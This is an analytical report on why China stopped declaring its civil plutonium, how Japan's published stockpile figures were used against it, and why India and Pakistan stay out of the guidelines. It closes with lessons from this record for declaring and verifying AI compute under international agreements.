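Enforcing the condition is harder. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Chinese–Russian terms involve less verification than the terms of US nuclear trade with China. The two governments could secretly change the Chinese–Russian terms, and only Russia could act on a violation. The institute doubts that Russia would risk its large nuclear business with China over the blanket plutonium, or would even know if China diverted it.

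A US accusation casts further doubt on Russia's reliability as an enforcer. According to Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*, a US official named DiNanno said that Russia was helping China develop weapon-grade material. The article gives no evidence for this claim. If he is right, Russia is helping China evade the condition that Russia is responsible for enforcing.

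The condition may also weaken with time. Zhang mentions two Chinese factories that could supply later fuel, the MOX plant at Jinta and an enriched uranium fuel line at Baotou. Once a CFR-600 ran on Chinese fuel, the obligation would no longer rest on the fuel, only on the Russian technology in the reactor.

### Estimating the undeclared stock

The capacity of China's pilot reprocessing plant is a starting point for a rough estimate of how much plutonium the country has left undeclared. The plant is designed to reprocess about 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and a tonne of ordinary spent fuel contains about 10 kg of plutonium, so at full capacity it would separate about 500 kg a year.

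The plant has probably separated much less than that, though the main unknown is how much of the time it has operated. At a fifth of its capacity it would separate 100 kg a year, and at four fifths 400 kg. Over the six years from the start of 2019 to the end of 2024, this comes to between 600 and 2,400 kg. Adding the 40.9 kg that China last declared, for 2016, would put its stock at the end of 2024 between about 640 and 2,440 kg, or 16 to 60 times the declared figure.

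The range is wide because nobody outside China knows how often the plant runs. One entry on the Annex B form would replace the range with a single figure. International tables can include little of this plutonium. Kobayashi's table, which uses IPFM data, still gives China's total as 3 tonnes, of which 2.9 are military.

The demonstration plants would matter far more because each is designed to reprocess about 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, yielding 2 tonnes of plutonium at full capacity and 1 tonne at half. In about one and a half to three years, one plant could separate as much plutonium as China has in its weapons programme, although plutonium from ordinary power station fuel is less suitable for warheads.

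Kobayashi separately estimates how much weapon-grade plutonium two Canadian-supplied heavy-water reactors at Qinshan, in Zhejiang province, could produce. He assumes that such a reactor can make 0.8 grams a day for each megawatt of output. Multiplying this by 728 megawatts and 300 days of operation gives about 175 kg a year for each reactor, or 350 kg for the two. At 3.5 kg per warhead, this would be enough for 100 warheads a year.

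The calculation applies a figure for thermal output to electrical output. The Sasakawa study group derives the same 0.8 grams from an American graphite reactor and applies it to thermal output, but 728 megawatts is the electrical output of a Qinshan reactor. Power stations turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so Kobayashi's method, applied to thermal output, would give over 1,000 kg of plutonium a year for the two reactors.

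But separating the plutonium would be a serious obstacle. To keep it weapon-grade, operators would have to remove the fuel from the reactor early, when a tonne contains less than 1 kg of plutonium. China would have to reprocess more than 350 tonnes of this fuel a year, about seven times the pilot plant's capacity, to get even Kobayashi's 350 kg. The pilot plant and the first demonstration plant together could treat 250 tonnes a year, yielding less than 250 kg, and only if they stopped reprocessing ordinary fuel.

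The study group's own projection is higher. It thinks civil plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, "if political risks are disregarded". At 4 kg per warhead, this would require 400 kg a year, then 800 kg. The two breeders could not supply that much alone at the rates above, so the projection seems to depend on the heavy-water reactors and on enough reprocessing capacity to treat their fuel.

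### Why China may have stopped

China has given no public reason for stopping. The nearest thing to an official position is in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an April 2026 national report by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry writes that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and "in light of national conditions", and that disclosing sensitive information can harm security. The report does not mention the plutonium guidelines.

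#### Military use

The most serious suspicion is that China wants civil plutonium for its growing arsenal. Kobayashi reports that the US Department of Defense considers this possible. China has never declared an end to making plutonium for weapons, although IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* concludes that China closed its military reactors in the 1980s. Civil and military work also overlap in China's nuclear industry. The Sasakawa study group describes CNNC, which runs the reprocessing sites, as central to producing warheads.

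Kobayashi sees another reason for suspicion in the estimates of China's warheads and military plutonium. One estimate of the arsenal rose from 350 warheads at the beginning of 2022 to 500 two years later, an increase that would have required 450 to 600 kg of plutonium, but IPFM's estimate of the military stock stayed at 2.9 tonnes. He suggests that the data may be out of date, the difference may lie within the margin of error, or China may have added civil plutonium to the military stock.

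The 2.9 tonnes already include the plutonium in warheads. IPFM starts from the 3.2 tonnes that the two military reactors made and subtracts about 360 kg for nuclear tests and production losses. Building a warhead moves plutonium from storage into a weapon without changing the total, so these figures are not evidence of diversion.

IPFM's estimate of 2.9 tonnes of plutonium suggests a limit on China's arsenal. At 4 kg per warhead, that would be enough for about 725 warheads, or between 575 and 875 given the estimate's margin of error of 0.6 tonnes. The estimate of 600 warheads for early 2025 is within this range. The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would take about 4 tonnes at 4 kg each, or 3 tonnes if Chinese designers need only 3 kg.

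An arsenal well above 1,000 warheads would therefore be good evidence of a new source of plutonium. The study group writes that continued growth over the next two years would already strongly suggest military use of civil technology. However, the old stock could still supply enough plutonium for an increase from 600 to 800 warheads.

It is also unclear why a plan to divert plutonium would require China to stop declaring. Nobody verifies the figures, and a low or false number would have drawn less attention than silence. But a government that thought it might use the civil stock later would have a reason not to publish a series of totals, because a withdrawal would show up as a sudden fall. Ford and Countryman, who both worked on non-proliferation at the US State Department, say there is "no evidence" that China intends to divert the plutonium. They worry that it could decide to later.

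#### Secrecy about the new plants

China may have stopped its declarations simply to keep the performance of its plants secret. Its last declarations showed that the stock had grown by only 27 kg in six years, when a pilot plant at full capacity would have separated 500 kg in a single year. Foreign governments would have learned from later figures whether the engineers had solved the problems.

The government is secretive about the rest of the programme too. The ministry's 2026 report describes China's gas-cooled reactors, small reactors and fusion experiments at some length, but leaves out the CFR-600s and the reprocessing plants. Outsiders can follow the construction of all the omitted facilities in satellite images, but they cannot see how much plutonium comes out, which a declaration would include.

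Commercial secrecy is the best-supported explanation, partly because it fits the timing. But the timing does not rule out a military motive, since a government that wanted to keep the option of using civil plutonium in weapons would have stopped reporting at about the same time.

#### Neglect

Neglect is a much less convincing explanation for China's missing declarations after eight years than it was after the first year or two. Other governments have sent their figures late or not at all, and IPFM initially listed the Chinese declaration as yet to arrive. But China has kept up other nuclear reporting, and its last declaration was only a short note with a form attached. Journalists and researchers have also raised the matter publicly, so officials can hardly have overlooked it.

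#### Reciprocity

Chinese diplomats argue that states with different arsenals and security problems should not have to be equally open. In the 2026 report, the ministry also calls it unfair to ask China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose forces are much larger. One could extend this argument to plutonium, and China's 1997 promise was already narrower than those of the other eight governments.

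But the ministry does not make that connection itself, and the argument does not fit the history well. When China stopped reporting, the United States, Russia and the other participants all continued, and most of them had far larger civil stocks. China also does not object to civil plutonium figures in themselves, since it quotes Japan's when it criticises Japan's stock. Ford and Countryman call China's own programme hypocritical given its complaints about Japan.

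### Foreign responses

The end of China's declarations attracted wider notice in March 2021, when the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, published a study of China's civil nuclear industry. Ford, who had served under Donald Trump, and Countryman, who had served under Barack Obama, wrote the preface together to show that the concern was bipartisan. They asked governments around the Pacific to discuss whether the region needed industrial reprocessing, and to pause their plutonium programmes in the meantime.

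Indian Defense News' *China Nuclear Reprocessing To Create Stockpiles Of Weapons-Level Materials* (2021) reported that the study recommended that Washington urge China to join the United States, Japan and South Korea in sharing information on their plutonium and enriched uranium and on their capacity to make more. The other three would offer to delay their own plutonium production and fast reactors if China did the same. Zhang, who contributed to the study, asked only that China resume reporting on time and offer its plutonium recycling plants for IAEA monitoring. China's embassy in Washington and the US Departments of State and Energy did not immediately respond to questions.

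China has not visibly taken up Zhang's second suggestion. The ministry's 2026 report says China has offered 30 facilities for IAEA safeguards, including a heavy-water reactor, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line, but it does not name any reprocessing plant or breeder reactor.

American officials have since focused on what China might do with the plutonium. The United States is also in a weak position to complain about missing declarations because it did not submit its own for 2019 and 2023.

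Japanese researchers have followed the programme closely because an expansion of China's arsenal would affect their country directly. Kobayashi sees little room for Japan in arms control talks between nuclear-weapon states, but thinks Japan can press China to keep its promises on peaceful use. He expects China to care about its reputation among countries that accept full safeguards, and to fear that diversion might lead some of them to leave the NPT. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), which scores governments on their nuclear policies, gave China 27 out of 47 points for non-proliferation, two fewer than the year before. It includes the missing declarations among its criticisms, but does not specify how many points China lost for them.

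The guidelines give the IAEA no authority to demand a declaration, and the agency has continued to work with China. In May 2026 it held its international conference on fast reactors in Beijing. *Hszinek Putyintól* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reported that the Russian state company Rosatom would present the results of its fast reactor and reprocessing work with China at the conference. That September, the agency signed an agreement with a CNNC subsidiary to cooperate on gas-cooled reactors, according to Global Times' *CNNC, IAEA sign HTGR cooperation agreement to share China's advanced nuclear experience*.

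The criticism has had no visible effect. By March 2026, five years after the American study, China had still sent no figures for 2017 or any later year. In those five years it had finished one breeder reactor and most of another.

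## What states gain and lose by declaring

A government that declares its plutonium can hope to reassure its neighbours and keep the goodwill of the countries that supply its nuclear fuel and technology, but it also gives its critics an official figure to use against it. Japan has experienced both. It reports its plutonium in more detail than the other participants. It also has more to explain, because its 47 tonnes made up 95 percent of the separated plutonium held by countries without nuclear weapons at the end of 2016, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Aiming for reduction in plutonium stocks and adoption of new international norms* (2019).

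### Japan's policy of no surplus

Japan first published annual figures in 1994, three years before the guidelines. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2008) described the yearly report as part of an effort to make the country's plutonium use transparent to the public at home and abroad. In 1994 the commission also set out an explicit policy against surplus plutonium, which it now calls the principle of "not possessing plutonium without specific purposes". To show that it was following the policy, it published forecasts of plutonium supply and demand up to 2010, according to Green Action's *Comparison of 3 Japanese Government/Atomic Energy Commission (JAEC) Decisions* (2006).

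Japan's policy of holding no surplus plutonium was easy to satisfy on paper because, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2017, the government did not regard plutonium as surplus if there was any plan to use it, however far in the future. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, still holds plutonium that has an intended use but no date for it. Its plans for the three fiscal years from April 2026 list the amount it will use as "undecided" because the nuclear regulator is still reviewing its experimental fast reactor, Joyo.

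### The ceiling of 2018

Japan tightened the policy on 31 July 2018. In the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018), which replaced a statement from 2003, the commission wrote that "Japan will reduce the size of its plutonium stockpile." It added that the stock was "not to increase from the current level", provided that the government and industry carried out five measures:

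- The government would approve reprocessing only as far as reactors needed the fuel, and would check that they used it in good time.
- Operators would keep the plutonium waiting between reprocessing and irradiation to a minimum.
- Electricity companies would work together to reduce the stock in Britain and France.
- Owners of research plutonium would consider disposing of it if they had no concrete plan for its immediate use.
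- The companies would expand their storage for spent fuel, which makes reprocessing less urgent.

The commission did not say how many tonnes "the current level" was, and The Japan Times (2018) noted the lack of a numerical target. But the commission released its figure for the end of 2017, 47.3 tonnes, at the same time. An agency report in Fox Business, *Japan pledges to reduce plutonium, but doesn't say how*, also gave the stock as about 47 tonnes. It is therefore safe to infer a ceiling of about 47 tonnes.

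In *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile*, Suzuki and Takubo (2018) welcomed the decision but doubted that it would guarantee a smaller stockpile. The economy ministry can limit how much plutonium the new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho separates, but the government has no legal power to make electricity companies burn it at a matching rate. Rokkasho could separate 8 tonnes a year, while the four operating reactors licensed for MOX fuel could together use about 2 tonnes. The commission also did not define the "minimum" working stock, nor had the negotiators of the guidelines.

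Japan has kept to the ceiling so far. By the end of 2025 its stock was 2.9 tonnes below the 2017 level. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the stock to fall from 44.4 tonnes to 43.7 tonnes in March 2027 and 43.6 tonnes in March 2028, then rise to as much as 45.0 tonnes in March 2029. Rokkasho should start recovering plutonium in the year to March 2028, with up to 0.6 tonnes that year and up to 1.4 tonnes the next. The Takahama power station plans to use about 0.7 tonnes in each of the first two years and none in the third.

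The MOX factory next to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant will not start making fuel until fiscal 2030, and the operators say that plutonium takes about four years to get from the reprocessing plant to a power station as fuel. The commission therefore expects Japan's stock to grow for a time. A stock of 45.0 tonnes would be 2.3 tonnes below the 2017 level. At full capacity, Rokkasho could add that much in about three and a half months if no reactor burned any plutonium.

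### Publication or American pressure

The timing of the 2018 decision suggests American influence. A 1988 agreement with the United States lets Japan use plutonium for peaceful purposes, and its initial 30-year term ended on 16 July 2018, two weeks before the commission announced the new policy. In June the US State Department and National Security Council asked Japan to reduce its stock, according to a Nikkei report cited by WISE International. Days later the Japanese foreign minister, Taro Kono, called nuclear cooperation with the United States "unstable" (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2018, *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again*). On 5 July the commission used its annual white paper to endorse a reduction, which the Associated Press (2018) called an "apparent response" to pressure from Washington, which was then trying to persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

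Kono linked the two subjects. Kazinform's *Japan-U.S. nuclear pact extended amid int'l concern about plutonium stockpile* quotes him as saying that Japan would do all it could to maintain the non-proliferation regime while keeping the agreement, and that reducing the stock would be important. The National Security Archive (2018), an American research group, cites reports that Kono pushed the change forward and that China had also applied pressure.

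But the June request cannot have started the change, because The Japan Times (2017) had reported the previous October that the commission expected a long-term reduction. The agreement was not in obvious danger either. According to Nikkei Asian Review's *Japan and US to extend civilian nuclear pact* (2018), the State Department said in January that it did not intend to cancel or renegotiate the agreement.

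Officials in the Obama administration had expressed misgivings before the request, however. The Nautilus Institute reports that the administration also pushed Japan to send several hundred kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium to the United States, because it worried about security at the Japanese site. The two governments agreed in 2014 to transfer 331 kg. Japan also had its own reason to change the policy after the Fukushima accident, because the reactors meant to burn the plutonium were slow to restart.

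Publishing figures did little by itself to limit Japan's plutonium stock. Japan owned about 10 tonnes in 1993, and the stock more than quadrupled over the next 24 years, even though the government published figures in almost all of those years. Publication cannot explain the 1994 policy against surplus plutonium either, because the two began in the same year. Both were more likely responses to foreign criticism of the programme.

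American pressure is therefore the better-supported explanation for the 2018 decision, though it may only have made an existing plan firmer. US officials could probably have learned the size of the stock without Japan's published figures, but journalists, legislators and independent critics would have found that much harder. Outsiders also needed those figures to interpret Japan's promise not to exceed "the current level".

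### Chinese use of Japan's figures

In 2026 Chinese officials and experts repeatedly used Japan's plutonium as evidence that it wanted nuclear weapons. In January the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published a 30-page report with a research institute linked to CNNC, which operates China's reprocessing sites. According to *‘রাতারাতি’ পারমাণবিক অস্ত্র তৈরি করতে সক্ষম জাপান*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, the report accused Japan of having far more plutonium than its power stations needed. It also drew on a remark by Joe Biden about how quickly Japan could build a bomb, and on a 1994 Greenpeace study suggesting that Japan might have made about 40 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. The association could have made much of this case even if Japan had published nothing.

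China made the accusation officially in April, at a conference in New York to review the NPT. In its *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that Japan "consistently manufactures and stockpiles plutonium far beyond civilian needs" and was "only inches away from crossing the nuclear threshold". The evidence, in a footnote, came from Japan's own status report: 44.4 tonnes of plutonium in total, 8.6 of them in Japan, and another 191 tonnes still in spent fuel. The ministry asked the conference to call for a timetable to correct the imbalance between supply and demand, and to have the IAEA inspect Japan more often and more intensively. It also urged other countries to be cautious about nuclear energy cooperation with Japan.

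Press coverage such as 聯合新聞網's *中示警：日「只差一把螺絲刀」 能生產5500枚核彈頭*, a Taiwanese report, attributes to China an estimate that Japan could build about 5,500 warheads. The ministry's paper gives no such number. The estimate probably comes from dividing 44.4 tonnes of plutonium by 8 kg, the significant quantity, which gives 5,550.

In July a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, Jiang Bin, cited the 44.4 tonnes and said Japan had long been capable of "a rapid nuclear breakout" (Xinhua, *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"*, 2026). In October CACDA's secretary general, Dai Huaicheng, told the Russian news agency TASS that the stock was theoretically enough for several thousand warheads. He was already using the figures for the end of 2025, which Japan had published that August (1news.az, *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*). Dai also said that Japan could in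 theory make thousands of warheads within tens of days (Мамаев, *В Китае предупредили о возможных ядерных амбициях Токио*, 2026).

Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, rejected the accusations at the conference, saying that Japan limited nuclear energy "exclusively" to peaceful purposes (Jiji Press' *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting*). Five days later, a Chinese representative raised the imbalance again, and a Japanese representative called China's arguments groundless (Jiji Press' *China Raps Japan Again at NPT Review Conference*).

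Japan gave its fullest answer in a statement published by its Permanent Mission to the United Nations. Japan said that all its plutonium was for peaceful use, including as MOX fuel, and was under "exceptionally stringent" IAEA safeguards. The IAEA had also drawn its "broader conclusion" about Japan, meaning that it had found all the nuclear material in the country to be in peaceful activities. This finding is strong evidence against the charge that Japan is diverting plutonium, but it does not explain why Japan needs so much.

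### From tonnes to warheads

China has a good case that Japan's stock is too large. At the 0.7 tonnes a year planned for Takahama, 44.4 tonnes would last 63 years. Even if Japan's four MOX-burning reactors used 2 tonnes a year, it would last 22 years. Carlson (2018), in *Mitigating Security Risks from Separated Plutonium*, suggests that a working stock of more than two to three years' use might be unreasonable. By that measure, Japan could justify at most 6 tonnes, which is three years' use at the higher rate.

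The argument about 5,500 warheads is much weaker. At the end of 2025, 34.5 of Japan's 44.4 tonnes were in Britain and France, where Japan could not simply collect them. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about 1,240 weapons at 8 kg each, and Japan would first have to separate some of that plutonium from MOX fuel.

Dai also compared the stock with the few kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in a simple warhead, but most of the stock is plutonium from power station fuel, which is harder to make into a weapon. No inventory can support his claim about how quickly Japan could make one, because that depends on whether Japan has secretly designed a weapon and built the workshops to make it. Neither the declarations nor the status report covers that.

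The ministry's statement that Japan "owns operational reprocessing plant" is hard to reconcile with the commission's plans. Japan is decommissioning the plant at Tokai, and Rokkasho was still under construction. The commission expected no plutonium from either plant in the year to March 2027.

The harm this has done to Japan is hard to measure. China could have roughly estimated Japan's holdings in Britain and France from those countries' declarations, since nearly all the foreign plutonium there is Japanese. But Japan could have disputed an estimate more easily than its own official figure. The detail also helps Japan, because anyone who reads the ministry's footnote can see that four fifths of the plutonium was abroad. China has avoided the same treatment by publishing no figures since those for 2016.

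### Why India and Pakistan stay out

India has the largest civil plutonium programme outside the guidelines. Carlson reports that it declined an invitation to join. The nuclear scholars Sharon Squassoni and Cindy Vestergaard have proposed that both India and Pakistan start reporting. They argue that governments have worked hard to reduce civil HEU but have neglected civil plutonium, which terrorists might steal. Annual figures would show that each country was keeping track of its material, and could help the two nuclear-armed rivals trust each other and understand each other's capabilities. Reporting would be South Asia's first transparency measure for civil plutonium.

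Contributors to South Asian Voices, an online magazine about the region's security, doubted that India or Pakistan would agree to declare its civil plutonium. One estimated that India had about 400 kg of separated civil plutonium under IAEA safeguards and saw no incentive to declare it a second time. This objection overlooks that India's safeguards reports to the IAEA are confidential, so a public declaration would give Pakistan information it cannot get from them.

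A better reason for India not to declare is the lack of a reward. India wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Another contributor to South Asian Voices notes that India blames Chinese opposition for its exclusion and does not think a better record would help. India already takes part in all 13 international instruments against terrorism, so one more voluntary commitment seems unlikely to get it admitted. The contributor also argues that the declarations would not help anyone detect a theft in time, and that India is not used to publishing such information.

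India's position outside the NPT is another difficulty. The guidelines refer to obligations under the treaty, which India rejects as discriminatory because it allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. India would not want its reporting linked to the treaty's obligations for countries without nuclear weapons.

The rivalry with Pakistan makes unverified figures less useful, because either government could mislead the other by leaving material out. The contributor who made this point cited Japan's omission of 640 kg as proof that nobody checks the declarations, so Japan's openness about its plutonium has also supplied an argument against joining. The same contributor preferred a bilateral exchange. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every year, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them, and could add their civil plutonium. Each would then disclose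 something only if the other did. But other countries might learn nothing from the exchange, and the two governments would still have to agree on how to check the figures.

Pakistan has even less to declare. According to a third article in South Asian Voices, it has no civil reprocessing and therefore no separated civil plutonium. It could declare only about 2 tonnes in spent fuel, which is already under IAEA safeguards. Pakistan also keeps its military stock deliberately ambiguous and would not report any plutonium it no longer needed for defence.

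Pakistan worries most about India's plutonium outside safeguards, and India's joining the Guidelines might not reveal it. If India declared only the 400 kg under safeguards, it would improve its reputation while leaving out nearly all of its roughly 10 tonnes of separated plutonium. Squassoni and Vestergaard hope mainly for a better understanding of each side's capabilities, which depends on India declaring more than the Guidelines require.

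### Proposals for reform

Most proposals for strengthening the arrangement would either give readers better figures or make governments reduce their stocks. The most detailed come from Carlson, a former Australian official, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group, whose members include Suzuki and a former vice chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission.

| Proposal | Who makes it | Main obstacle | Adopted? |
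|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in kilograms, with foreign plutonium listed by owner | Carlson | Reveals more about how plants perform | By Japan, for its own plutonium |
| Reports on time | Zhang, for China | No penalty for late reports | No |
| Indian membership | Carlson; Squassoni and Vestergaard | No clear benefit to India | No; India declined |
| Similar guidelines for HEU | Seven of the nine governments, in 1997 | Commercial secrecy and submarine fuel | No; three governments report voluntarily |
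| Limits on stocks or on how long plutonium is stored | Carlson; Sasakawa Peace Foundation; Carnegie Endowment | Several stocks are already far too large | Only Japan's own ceiling |
| Joint disposal | Sasakawa Peace Foundation | Risks of transport | Only in separate deals between governments |
| IAEA custody of excess plutonium | Sasakawa Peace Foundation; Carlson suggests studying it | Defining "excess"; loss of national control | No |

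More precise figures would be the easiest of these changes to introduce, because plants already keep accounts in kilograms. A list of owners would allow closer checks on plutonium held abroad. Neither Carlson nor the Sasakawa group asks for a fixed reporting date, though a deadline would at least have shown sooner that China had stopped reporting and was not simply late.

Limits on plutonium would require more of countries with large stocks than declarations do. The Sasakawa group wants governments to promise to reduce their stocks, and to reprocess only when they know who will use the plutonium and have published a plan for its use. These rules follow Japan's 2018 policy, and the group hopes Japan will persuade other countries to adopt it. The Carnegie Endowment proposed a stricter rule for Japan, a limit of perhaps five years between separating plutonium and using it. During the original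 talks, the other participants had already rejected a timetable for reducing stocks that the United States proposed. Even Japan would struggle to comply if the Rokkasho reprocessing plant ran at full capacity. The group cites a calculation that at least 13 reactors would have to burn MOX fuel to reduce the stock significantly, and Japan has four that do. One member of the group, an assistant to the president of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, asked not to be listed as supporting the recommendations.

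The group's plan for joint disposal would bring together Britain, France, Japan, Russia, the United States and the IAEA. Britain, for example, could take over foreign plutonium for a fee and dispose of it with its own. It had already taken ownership of 8.5 tonnes of foreign plutonium by January 2017, and in 2025 it agreed to take Italy's. Suzuki and Takubo argue that both countries would gain if Britain also took over the Japanese plutonium it holds, since Britain has no factory to turn it into MOX fuel and shipping it to Japan would be a security risk. The transfer would cut the total Japan owns, which is the figure China quotes, from 44.4 to about 22.7 tonnes without moving or destroying any plutonium.

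IAEA custody would revive an idea that governments could not agree on in 1982. The Sasakawa group considered several definitions of "excess", including everything without a plan for use within about three years, and chose whatever exceeds a reasonable working stock. Japan would hand over about 42 tonnes if it kept three years' supply at Takahama's planned rate, or about 38 tonnes if it kept three years' supply at the 2 tonnes a year that its reactors could burn. It would regain the right to use the plutonium once it had a plan, and experts chosen jointly with the IAEA might judge whether the plan was reasonable. Who decides on release was also the hardest question in the earlier talks.

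Carlson thinks a new international plutonium bank could be expensive and that moving plutonium to and from it would be dangerous. He suggests gathering stocks in countries such as Britain and France under IAEA oversight. For Japan this would mostly be a legal change, because more than three quarters of its plutonium is already in Britain and France.

The participants have no active forum for negotiating any of this. They have met every year in the past, but Carlson says the meetings led to agreement on the 2009 update to the guidelines and otherwise mainly prompted governments to produce their figures and share policy changes. He wanted the United States, Britain, France and Japan to turn the group into a regular forum that could write a code of conduct.

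## What this record implies for declarations of AI compute

Researchers have proposed that governments declare their AI compute, usually as part of a binding agreement to limit AI development. The plutonium guidelines are weaker than such an agreement, because governments publish figures without accepting limits or letting anyone verify what they publish. The guidelines' record is therefore a useful test of what compute declarations could achieve without limits or verification.

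### What researchers have proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring organisations with thousands of AI chips to declare confidentially what they own and how they use it. Other governments would check that the declarations were accurate and complete, for example through security features in the chips, sensors attached to them, and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues regard ownership as less sensitive than use, because a declaration of use would cover a company's models, data and code.

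The most detailed terms are in a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It measures compute in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Each government would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would send an international body the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need the register to enforce the treaty's ban on large training runs.

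*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these two. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how owners use their chips.

Other suggestions are closer to the plutonium guidelines. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that the United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path that starts with limited declarations about hardware, moves to yearly confidential exchanges on the location and capacity of data centres, and adds verified limits only later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied states share limited, aggregated information about data centres while they build a chip registry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*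 (2026) argues generally for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

Supporters of these ideas cite several precedents. Scher and colleagues mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their large warships, and the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Both treaties combined declarations with limits. Searches of the web and recent preprints found no proposal that uses the plutonium guidelines as a precedent, so the lessons drawn from them here are inferences. The table lists these inferences separately from published proposals.

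| Design choice | Plutonium guidelines | Published proposals for compute | Inference from the plutonium record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes, without isotopic composition | H100-equivalents, with chip types and serial numbers | Number of each type of chip, and power used at each site |
| Military holdings | Left out until the government releases them | All large clusters, wherever they are | A national total that includes military chips, with locations for civil sites only |
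| Held or owned | Held, with notes on ownership | Both location and ownership | Held, listed by the owner's country |
| In transit | A note that governments word differently | 14 days' notice of each transfer | A separate line; the exporter counts chips until they arrive |
| Rounding | To 100 kg | None, since the register lists individual chips | Small enough to reveal any cluster that matters |
| Deadline | None for yearly figures | Every 90 days | The same quarterly date for everyone |
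| Missed report | No consequence | Questions, then investigation and penalties | Automatic public notice, then an outside estimate |

### Chips, operations or power

A simple count of chips would become less informative every year, because newer chips do more work. Annex B has the same weakness, because it ignores isotopic composition. Converting the count to total operations per second would solve this, but chips calculate faster at lower precision, so two governments that assumed different precisions could honestly declare different totals for the same chips.

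Readers can also mistake one unit for another. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, write that the world has 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. The 20.2 million figure is therefore probably in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips may be quite different.

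Electrical power is the easiest measure for outsiders to check. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. But outsiders cannot tell from power alone what a building is for. Cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. An owner can also get more computing from the same supply by installing more efficient chips.

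The most useful declaration would give the number of each type of chip and the power supply at each large site. Readers could then calculate operations per second by the same method and use the power figures as a rough check. If a government declared 50,000 H100s, which would draw about 50 megawatts, at a site that drew 100 megawatts, other governments could ask what was using the rest.

### Civil and military compute

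Copying the plutonium guidelines' exemption for military stocks would leave a larger gap in compute declarations than in plutonium declarations, because a company could switch the same chips between civil and military work almost at once. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that defence contractors already partner with AI companies to develop military applications.

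Governments could instead decide which chips to declare by where they are or who owns them. That would be easier to apply, but a government could shrink its declaration by moving chips to a military base or selling them to its defence ministry. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend that governments avoid putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, because inspection would become much harder.

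As a compromise, governments could declare a national total that includes military chips but give locations only for civil sites. Other governments would learn how much compute a rival had without learning where its armed forces kept their chips. Some governments may not accept even this, given Russia's and China's reservations about reporting surplus military plutonium.

Governments are sometimes willing to share secret locations with each other in private. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. However, they did so as part of a bargain that limited the weapons, and a voluntary declaration would not offer such a bargain.

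### Who holds, owns and uses a data centre

Plutonium can belong to one country and be in another, and so can chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the companies operating them often have their headquarters in another country. It also cites an estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's compute capacity, while Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of AI compute. These figures suggest that the American share would be larger by ownership than by location, but they measure different things, so the gap between them is not an estimate of American compute abroad.

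Compute also has users, who may be in a different country from the chips or their owner. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Norway with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It uses 40,000 itself and rents the other 60,000 to a Japanese developer.

| H100-equivalents | Norway | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Owned | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Used | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

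A Japanese developer might use an American-owned data centre in Norway. Adding the compute located in Norway to the compute owned by the United States would count that data centre twice, just as adding the plutonium held in Britain to the plutonium owned by Japan would count Japan's plutonium in Britain twice. But figures for who uses the compute have no equivalent in the plutonium declarations. Japan cannot use its plutonium in Britain without shipping it out, whereas the developer can train a model in Norway and copy it home over the internet. The figures for location and ownership would not show this.

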